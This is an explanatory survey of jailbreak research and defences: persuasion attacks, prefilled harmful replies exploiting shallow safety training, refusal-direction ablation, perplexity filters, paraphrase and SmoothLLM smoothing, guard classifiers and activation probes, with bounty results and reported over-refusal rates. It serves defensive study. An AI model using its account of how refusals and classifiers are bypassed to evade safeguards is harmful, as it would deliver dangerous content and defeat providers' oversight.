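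*Call Me A Jerk*, an earlier study by the same team (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini, where persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, a Knowledge at Wharton article from the business school where most of the team work, concludes that newer models are harder to sway. They may well be, but the earlier study included an easier request, to insult the user, so the two increases aren't directly comparable. The article also reports that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance in the new study, but the pooled rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9.

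Meincke and colleagues suggest that models absorb social habits from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that human raters then reward replies that seem polite and cooperative. This explanation is a version of competing objectives. The experiment is consistent with it but doesn't test it, since that would require models that differ in their training. None of the prompts contained anything technically odd, so a filter that looks for strange characters or known jailbreak phrases would not catch them. The results favour a check that considers only what the answer would reveal, regardless of who is asking and why.

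### Safety training that changes mainly the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues asked a different question: once a prompt has got past the initial refusal, why does nothing stop the rest of the answer? They compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. For each of 330 harmful requests they had a harmful answer, written by a jailbroken model. At position k, they gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the next token. If A(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for token v, and B(v) is the base model's, the difference at that position is

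D(k) = Σ A(v) × log(A(v) / B(v))

summed over every token v in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they diverge. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. Given a harmful answer that was already under way, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the base model would.

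The opening of a reply matters so much because a base model already tends to continue a refusal with more refusal, as human writers do. When the researchers started the reply with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Safety training can therefore achieve almost perfect scores on direct requests by making the model likely to open with one of a few stock phrases. Llama 2's chat model began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful requests with one of two such phrases.

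Ordinary training gives the model little reason to learn more than to open with a refusal. People who write example replies don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model produces, and once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. This can hide a weakness, because the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training cuts the first probability to 0.1% and leaves the second at 90%. A direct request then gets the harmful answer less than once in a thousand tries, but any method that produces the first token gets the rest nine times in ten.

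Qi and colleagues confirmed this by supplying the start of the answer. Llama 2's chat model almost never answered the requests when asked directly, but it gave harmful content 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied forty. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that the newer Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time when they started its reply with 100 tokens of harmful text.

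An attacker with only a chat box can't write any of the model's reply, so they have to find a prompt that makes the reply open compliantly. Shallow safety training explains why a compliant opening is enough for the jailbreak to work, but not why rewording a request produces one, so this explanation supplements Wei and colleagues' account. If it is right, training that also affects later parts of the reply should make reworded requests succeed less often.

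### Making refusal reach further into a reply

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tested training a model on examples that ordinary data lacks. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse straight away. Otherwise, they gave it between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to break off and refuse. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

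After this training, Llama 2 gave harmful content 2.8% of the time with five tokens already in place and 4.5% with forty. The token-level attack's success rate fell from 37% to 18% on one list of requests and from 66% to 19% on the other. The quality of ordinary replies barely changed. But none of these tests used a meaning-level attack.

Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction, and their results largely contradicted it. On Gemma 2, an attack that rewrites prompts in readable language succeeded 92% of the time against the ordinary model and 94% against a version with the deeper training. The deeper training helped on Llama 2 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its protection also weakened in long replies. When a reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, the deeper-trained Gemma 2 refused only about half the requests.

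Any-Depth Alignment works while the model is generating a reply and doesn't change its weights. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens the model's turn, and in training, refusals come right after that marker. The method inserts the marker again partway through the reply. In one version, the model then generates up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If the branch contains a refusal, the software stops the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and continues the reply. In the other version, a probe classifies the content as harmful or not from the model's activations at the inserted marker, without generating any text.

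Checking every 25 tokens, the probe cut the average success rate of four attacks on Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. Three of the four attacks reword prompts in readable language. The probe raised a false alarm on 0.4% of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. Each check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate classifier took up to half a second on a very long reply. None of these standard attacks was designed to fool the probe, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. The user may also see a few harmful tokens before the system stops the reply.

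Kumar and colleagues reached greater depth by changing the order of training. They scored each pair of replies by how far the untrained model's own answer resembled the safe reply rather than the unsafe one, then trained in three stages from easy pairs to hard. DPO penalises a model for drifting too far from a reference copy, so after each stage they replaced the reference with the newly trained model. To measure depth, they took unsafe replies and calculated

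log(probability before training) − log(probability after training)

for each token that actually appeared. This differs from Qi and colleagues' measure, which compares the models' predictions over the whole vocabulary. Between positions 20 and 100, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. In natural logarithms, a gap of 3.3 means that training made a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely, and a gap of 9.0 means about 8,000 times. By this measure, even the standard method did not act only on the opening. That may be partly because the unsafe replies came from the same collection as the training data, and DPO works by making such replies less likely.

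Across five attacks and three models, the average attack success rate fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% with staged training. False refusals stayed near zero, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by one to three percentage points. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the weakest result was against a meaning-level attack. On Llama 3, the improvement against the rewording attack from *Twenty Queries* was smaller than the variation between training runs. Staged training also reduced failures on thinly covered topics from 29.7% to 7.5%, so the gains may not have come from greater depth.

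Together, the experiments suggest that shallow training is the main reason forcing a reply's opening works, and part of the reason rewording works. This is a reason to prefer defences that keep checking during the reply. Training a model to change course partway through a reply has had mixed results against reworded requests. Reading the model's activations as it writes has done much better, at least in static tests, where the attacks aren't adapted to the defence.

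### Refusal and harmfulness inside the model

In a third line of work, researchers look for refusal inside the network. A model's activations at each step are a list of thousands of numbers, which define a point in a space with as many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They found that one direction largely controlled whether a model refused. Suppressing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

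Only someone with the model's weights can intervene in this way. But if refusal depends on one narrow signal, a rewording that weakens the signal could also be enough to get an answer. If so, a model whose refusals depend on more of the network should be harder to jailbreak by prompts alone.

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identified the neurons that responded most differently to matched harmful and harmless prompts. They switched these neurons off a few at a time during further safety training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without them, then switched them all back on at the end. The training used no jailbreak prompts. The average success rate of ten types of prompt-only attack fell from 42% to 13% on Gemma 2, from 48% to 18% on Llama 3, from 53% to 33% on a smaller Llama model and from 69% to 27% on Qwen 3. False refusals rose slightly on Gemma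 2 and stayed level or fell on the others.

The gains are large, but they may not come from spreading out the refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content. On Llama 3, it held the success rate of the same ten attacks to 16%, slightly better than their own method. Yet one technique for disabling safety neurons worked almost as well on that model as on an undefended one. A model can apparently resist reworded prompts while its refusals still depend on a small set of neurons, and much of the gain may come from additional safety training of any kind.

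A model might comply with a reworded request because its activations no longer represent the request as harmful, or because they do but the model still doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a direction for harmfulness distinct from the refusal direction, which had seemed to combine the two. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how models interpreted the request. The paper also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

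Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On a DeepSeek model with weak safety training, inserting the marker often failed to produce a refusal, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful content. After they fine-tuned Gemma 2 on harmful answers, the probe still caught about 90% of harmful replies 100 tokens long. If a probe can detect harmfulness in a model that has stopped refusing, a defender can act on the probe's output instead of relying on the model to refuse.

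The signal is much less clear at the point when the model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues found that just after the prompt, before the reply began, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped heavily. They separated as the reply grew. The probe may therefore be partly detecting harmful text that the model has already written, which any competent reader could recognise, rather than an internal sign that the prompt is harmful. For some reworded requests, there may be no clear internal sign of harm until the answer begins, so a probe applied only to the prompt would miss them.

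## Can checking or rewriting a prompt's wording stop jailbreaks?

Some of the earliest defences against jailbreaks work only on the text of the prompt. A provider can use them with any model, because they don't require retraining or access to the model's activations. Some block prompts that don't look like ordinary language. Others change the wording, on the theory that exact wording matters to an attack but not to a legitimate question. That theory holds up well for token-level attacks but much less well for jailbreaks in readable prose.

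### Filtering out improbable text

A perplexity filter is meant to catch the computed strings that token-level attacks add. A language model calculates the probability p of each token x_i, given the tokens before it. For a prompt of n tokens, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens))

If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent prose has low perplexity, and random characters have much higher perplexity. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold.

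Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore lets all of those requests through, and the model must refuse them itself. Perplexity is an average, so a long fluent prompt can mask a short burst of gibberish. To catch these bursts, the researchers also tested a version that scores ten tokens at a time and blocks the prompt if any stretch is too improbable. They tried both versions against the token-level attack GCG on five small open models. The ten-token version blocked every attack prompt, and the simpler version missed only 1% of the prompts on one model.

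On average, the simpler filter also blocked 6% of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the ten-token version blocked 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this far too many and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences instead of discarding them. They also tested attack strings optimised to look less improbable, and between a sixth and a third of these got past the ten-token version. They warned that better optimisation methods might raise that share.

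Meaning-level attacks contain almost nothing this kind of filter can detect, so any threshold that lets ordinary requests through will also let most of these attacks through.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A defender can also rewrite every prompt to remove any computed string, even one that no one has noticed. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave the target model only the paraphrase. They compared GCG's success rate with paraphrasing, its rate without paraphrasing, and the rate for the same harmful requests with no attack.

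| Target model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped little on Alpaca, because paraphrasing mostly returns a model to its usual behaviour, and Alpaca usually answered harmful requests even without the attack. The small improvement on Alpaca came from GPT-3.5, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

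Paraphrasing lowered the models' scores for answer quality by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a prompt instead of paraphrasing it, so the target model received an answer instead of a prompt, which may explain part of the drop. Paraphrasing also delays every reply because the target model can't start until another model has written the paraphrase, whereas a filter can run alongside the target model. The provider also has to keep the paraphrasing model's weights private, because Jain and colleagues showed that someone who has them can make the model reproduce an attack string intact.

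Retokenisation is a milder change that keeps the text the same but splits it into tokens differently. The word "studying", for example, might reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. An attack string computed for one way of splitting the text may fail under another. Jain and colleagues randomly skipped 40% of the steps that normally merge short pieces into longer ones. GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but didn't fall on Falcon. Vicuna's answers beat a reference model's 47.6% of the time, down from 54.4%. Retokenisation lowered answer quality, as paraphrasing did, but gave much less protection.

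### Random changes and a majority vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that computed attack strings are fragile. GCG's strings succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, but randomly changing a tenth of their characters could cut these rates to below 1%.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes some of the characters in each one. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the location of any attack string is unknown. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, the user receives one of them, chosen at random. Otherwise, including in a tie, the user receives a randomly chosen reply that wasn't labelled a jailbreak.

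Suppose there are ten copies, so an attack needs at least six jailbroken replies to win. If it survives the changes to each copy with probability s, independently of the others, its chance of winning is

Σ C(10, t) × s^t × (1 − s)^(10 − t), for t from 6 to 10

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. An attack with s = 0.3 wins about 5% of the time. One with s = 0.05 wins about three times in a million. But an attack with s = 0.8 wins about 97% of the time, which is more often than it would succeed against a single altered copy. Voting makes fragile attacks weaker and sturdy attacks stronger.

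Changing a few characters in a prompt works better against computed strings than against readable prompts. It can ruin a string that depends on every character, but a role or a story remains clear even in text full of typing errors, at least to a model that can read such text.

Robey and colleagues also derived a guarantee, assuming that an attack fails if at least k characters of its string change and succeeds otherwise. They could then use the prompt's length and the share of characters altered to calculate the chance that one copy is safe, and from that the chance that the vote is safe. Real attacks don't have such a sharp cut-off, and the guarantee doesn't cover jailbreaks without an added string. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the cut-off with a probabilistic assumption based on measured success rates. Its analysis covers only models with 7 billion parameters, and the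 fitted values may not hold for other attacks or models.

Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter against GCG and their own automated rewording attack. For SmoothLLM, they used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters altered. They set the filter's threshold as Jain's team did.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
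| Vicuna | Token-level | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Vicuna | Meaning-level | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | Token-level | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Meaning-level | 51% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | Token-level | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | Meaning-level | 48% | 40% | 25% |

Both defences nearly eliminated the token-level attack. The filter did little against the rewording attack on Vicuna and GPT-4. It did much better on GPT-3.5, possibly because the prompts that worked on that model were less fluent.

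SmoothLLM roughly halved the rewording attack's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, which suggests that typing errors can disturb even a readable jailbreak. The way the prompts were chosen probably explains part of the drop. These were static tests, in which the researchers attacked the undefended models and then sent the resulting prompts to the defended ones. The attack stops at the first wording that works, so some of its prompts may have barely worked, and a small change could make the model refuse them. An attacker working directly against the defended model could keep searching for a wording that still works after such changes.

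More recent models may also be better at reading damaged text. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM without its vote, using one altered copy of each prompt. The rewording attack's success rate fell only from 13.1% to 11.9% on GPT-5 and from 30.6% to 23.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. If each successful prompt had the average chance of surviving alteration, about 0.9 on GPT-5 and 0.8 on Gemini, a vote among ten copies would help the attacker. If some prompts always survived and the rest never did, the vote would change nothing. The vote helps the defender only to the extent that many prompts survive less than half the time.

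SmoothLLM with ten copies adds 900% to the model's usual computation, compared with perhaps 1% for Anthropic's newest classifiers. The copies can run at the same time, so the delay needn't be tenfold, but the user must wait until the judge has labelled them all. Using two copies takes much less computation and still helps against token-level attacks. Since a tie counts as safe, an attack succeeds only if it jailbreaks both copies. On Vicuna, using two copies with the best-performing kind of change cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14%.

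The user also gets an answer to a damaged version of their question. With 5% of characters altered, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Heavier alterations sometimes led models to reply that the prompt made no sense, and some judges wrongly count such replies as jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues found that a variant of the defense, which sometimes answers the unaltered prompt, avoided the loss on a test of following instructions and gave similar protection.

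### Changing the words but keeping the meaning

Summarising a prompt might remove a story that random typing errors leave intact. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept the copies and the vote but had the language model rewrite each copy. They used seven kinds of rewriting, including correcting the spelling, replacing words with synonyms, translating, paraphrasing and summarising. Summarising gave the most protection against the rewording attack, presumably because a short version tends to drop the framing and keep the harmful request. Summarising also damages harmless prompts by dropping details the user cares about.

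They therefore trained a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. They rewarded the network when the language model refused a jailbreak or correctly answered a harmless prompt. The network learned to favour summarising and reformatting for jailbreaks, and lighter changes, such as spelling correction, for harmless prompts.

The researchers tested several defences on Vicuna with the same 50 harmful requests. They first used prompts that had worked on the undefended model, then ran the rewording attack directly against each defended version. They measured quality by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model.

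| Defence on Vicuna | Rewording attack, static | Rewording attack, direct | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 86.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 36% | 70% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing scattered characters | 46% | 48% | 58.7% |
| Semantic smoothing, summaries only | 28% | 38% | 63.1% |
| Semantic smoothing, trained choice | 20% | 34% | 84.4% |

Paraphrasing looked effective in the static test but made almost no difference when the attack ran against the defended model. Semantic smoothing with the trained choice held up better and reduced quality only slightly. On GPT-3.5, it cut the direct attack's success rate from 52% to 20%. The training examples included jailbreaks from the same rewording attack, which may have inflated these results. The method was less effective against an attack that was absent from the training data and refines hand-written jailbreaks, but it still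 cut that attack's success rate on Vicuna from 90% to 42%.

Ji and colleagues also used paraphrasing to study what GCG's unreadable strings do. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and found that 83 of the paraphrases contained a recognisable framing, of the sort people use in readable jailbreaks. In the other 17, the string had disappeared. They then showed people a reply to a GCG prompt along with two paraphrased prompts, and asked which prompt had produced it. People were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The strings therefore seem to carry some meaning for the model. But the exact characters must also matter, since smoothing with paraphrases cut GCG's success on the same model from 100% to 12%.

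Semantic smoothing is slow. Each copy requires one model call to rewrite the prompt and another to answer it, and the second can't start until the first has finished. A judge then has to label every answer before the user sees anything.

### Rewriting only what looks suspicious

EvoDefense largely avoids this drawback by leaving most prompts unchanged. A small classifier first labels each prompt as safe or unsafe, and safe prompts go straight to the target model. For an unsafe prompt, a second model, the guard, writes a replacement that summarises the task, lists the risky elements and specifies what the target model should refuse and what it can safely answer. The target model receives only the replacement. A third model then scores the reply for safety. If the score is too low, the guard is shown its failed attempts and writes another replacement.

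In static tests, one round of rewriting cut the rewording attack's success rate from 13.1% to 2.2% on GPT-5, from 30.6% to 6.3% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 53.8% to 9.1% on Vicuna, and from 2.2% to 1.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. A second round cut the rate on Vicuna to 2.5%, and further rounds added little. Across seven models, the share of answers to ordinary prompts that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell by 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points. This drop may be larger on other prompts, because the classifier's training examples came from the same collection as the test prompts.

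Li and colleagues also ran an attack directly against the defended system, with up to 20 rounds to refine its strategy. The attack succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests to four open models, compared with 31% to 45% without a defence. But the guard had trained on examples from this attack, and the attack wasn't designed to get past EvoDefense.

The classifier matters most, because a jailbreak that it labels safe reaches the model unchanged. The version used in these tests missed between 9% and 19% of the rewording attack's prompts, depending on the target model. After the researchers also trained it on examples from a similar attack, it missed fewer than 2%. EvoDefense therefore depends heavily on recognising harmful meaning, not just on rewriting prompts, and it needs new training examples as attacks change.

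Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, instead developed a fixed rule that inserts punctuation at set points in every prompt. They found it with an evolutionary search that started with 50 random rules, tested each on 230 jailbreak prompts and scored how harmful the replies were. The search then recombined and varied the better rules for 105 generations. The finished rule needs no copies, vote or second model, so it adds hardly any delay.

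They tested it with 22 types of attack on 33 open-weight models. The average harmfulness of the replies fell from 6.65 to 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the share scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. The average quality of answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35, but these were all short factual questions. None included code or long documents, which stray punctuation might disrupt. A rival defense that randomly deletes parts of the prompt lowered quality by a similar amount but reduced average harmfulness only to 5.52.

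More than a quarter of the attack prompts still got a severely harmful reply, even though no attacker had adapted to the rule. Reš and colleagues don't claim that the rule protects against someone who knows it, since that person could predict exactly what the model would receive. They also didn't compare the rule with inserting the same amount of punctuation at random, so the evolutionary search may have contributed little. Because the same judge guided the search and scored the final test, some of the rule's apparent benefit may come from that judge's mistakes.

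### When rewriting makes a model less safe

Changing a harmful prompt can also make the model less likely to refuse it. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Vicuna answered 6% of plain harmful requests without retokenisation and 11% with it. The model had learned to refuse text split into tokens in the usual way, and some of that training didn't carry over to the same words split differently.

Li and colleagues recorded a far larger effect on Llama 3. An attack that refines hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 5.0% of requests with no defence, 45.9% with SmoothLLM using a single altered copy of the prompt, and 18.8% with semantic smoothing. Both defences lowered the attack's success on the three other open models. Llama 3's developers had probably trained it to refuse well-known jailbreaks of this type, and the defences' changes made the prompts harder to recognise. This fits Wei and colleagues'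 explanation that safety training covers fewer phrasings than the model can understand.

A provider can reduce this risk by also sending the model the original prompt and refusing if the model refuses either version. Rewriting could then no longer turn a refusal of the original into an answer. The extra check takes one more model call and may cause a few more false refusals.

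## Can a second model that reads for meaning stop jailbreaks?

EvoDefense's results depended heavily on the classifier that picked out suspicious prompts. A provider can skip the rewriting and block whatever such a classifier flags. A safeguard classifier is usually a language model itself, so it can recognise a harmful request inside a story or a role, which a perplexity filter would miss because the prose is fluent. Its task is also simpler than the main model's, because it only has to label text correctly, while the main model must be trained to balance refusal against helpfulness.

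### How to build a safeguard classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written policy it calls a constitution. The constitution lists forbidden kinds of content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and similar-looking kinds that are allowed, such as explanations of school chemistry. Without the list of allowed kinds, a classifier could learn to treat all chemistry as forbidden.

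A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes prompts for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They also add ordinary harmless requests from contractors. Because a model writes most of the data, the developer can cover a new danger by editing the policy and generating more examples.

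The next step is to fine-tune a language model to predict the labels. An input classifier gives the whole prompt one score. An output classifier has to score unfinished replies, because users see the text as the model writes it. If y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the classifier's estimate after t tokens that the full reply will be harmful, training minimises

−Σ [y log p_t + (1 − y) log(1 − p_t)]

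summed over every position t, plus a term that preserves the model's ability to predict text. The classifier is penalised for a low score early in a harmful reply, so it learns to predict where a reply is heading.

Finally, the developer sets the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false refusals. The limits included half a percentage point of extra refusals on real multi-turn conversations from a public collection, and five points on OR-Bench's suspicious-looking prompts.

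### From Llama Guard to the open models of 2026

Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for open safeguard models. Its policy had six categories of harm, including violence, weapons and self-harm (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and replies by hand, and the researchers used three-quarters of them to fine-tune a small Llama 2 model. The model reads the policy and the conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories violated. The probability it gives to the first word is the score.

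The policy is part of the input, so a user can change it without retraining the model. To teach the model to follow whatever policy it receives, the researchers sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy in a training example and changed the label to "safe".

Llama Guard's results depended on whose policy the test used. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service 0.764. The two were nearly level on OpenAI's test set, at 0.847 and 0.856 respectively. The paper also warns that Llama Guard was trained almost entirely on English and that a prompt could manipulate the guard.

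*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reviews later open models that extended this design. WildGuard also detects refusals, which helps because the same prompt can lead to either a refusal or a harmful answer. PolyGuard covers 17 languages. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as it arrives, while most open guards wait for the full reply. More recent models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 Safety and Shieldstral, accept a policy written by whoever deploys them, as Llama Guard already did in a simpler form.

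Some recent guards also write out their reasoning before they decide. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a reasoning guard, then removed only the reasoning, and found no loss of accuracy. A classifier with 395 million parameters that gave only a label reached an average F1 of 82.9 out of 100 with about a hundredth of the computation. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) Na suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, so the result may not extend to well-disguised jailbreaks.

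HaloGuard 2.0 is an open output guard that the start-up Astroware AI built from a constitution, much as Anthropic does. During development, the company found a flaw that could affect any output classifier. In its first training set, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. The company tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The guard classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs.

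An output guard with this flaw adds little protection against reworded requests, because a prompt that misleads the input classifier would probably mislead the guard too. Lenin and colleagues trained the guard further on 106,043 replies, then averaged the weights of the old and new versions. About half of the replies were unsafe, and about half of those turned harmful only partway through. The guard's average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. These benchmarks measure how well a guard labels a fixed collection of text, but an attacker can keep trying until the guard makes a mistake, so a high F1 is only weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

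### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrower purpose than most open guards have. The 2025 prototype had an input classifier and an output classifier, both fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Anthropic gave outside red-teamers ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer them all.

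An estimated 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards, though nine answered more than six. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the automated grader, for instance with long answers that matched more items on its checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply.

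The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. This version focused on chemical weapons, and they tested it with automatically generated jailbreak prompts, including 5,681 that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past safety training.

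The researchers discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safety training and included many of the most effective known attacks, so the 86% baseline doesn't mean that Claude usually failed. The tests were also static, although some prompts were designed with classifiers in mind.

This version increased computation by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, an increase that Anthropic notes wasn't statistically significant. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry.

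In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The prototype had withstood a similar number of hours of attack. Much of the difference may be because the prototype refused more readily, since the public demonstration covered the same subject as the more permissive version.

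The demonstration was easier for attackers than a real system would be. Participants could use the automated grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real deployment it could update them as attacks appeared.

This design's main weakness was that it checked inputs and outputs separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when they were read together.

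### Exchange classifiers and cascades

For the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the whole conversation. It first scores the prompt alone, then updates its score as each batch of new tokens arrives. They found that their input classifier could do this without special training. But the old output classifier had been a smaller model, so the new design needed 50% more computation.

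They reduced this cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage model and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was therefore

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

of the cost of running the second stage on everything. With a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, total computation fell to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier had needed.

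A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't block the user, so developers can make that stage very sensitive. They need to, because the second stage never examines an attack that the first stage misses. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

### A probe as the first stage

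The final system replaces the first-stage model with a linear probe, which uses activations that the main model has already computed. At token t, let ψ_t be the list of activations from all the model's layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

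Here w is the list of weights. A probe takes very little compute. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

One odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply. In training, the researchers therefore average the scores of the last M tokens:

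z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers found that averaging the probe's scores over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. The score of 8 alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which gives about 20%. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

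Training must also handle harmful exchanges that begin harmlessly. The label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to score the harmless opening as partly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position's error in proportion to e^(z̄_t), so a position with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening low, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

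They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores and the classifier's were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, so the two were less likely to miss the same attacks.

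In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to the Haiku classifier. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

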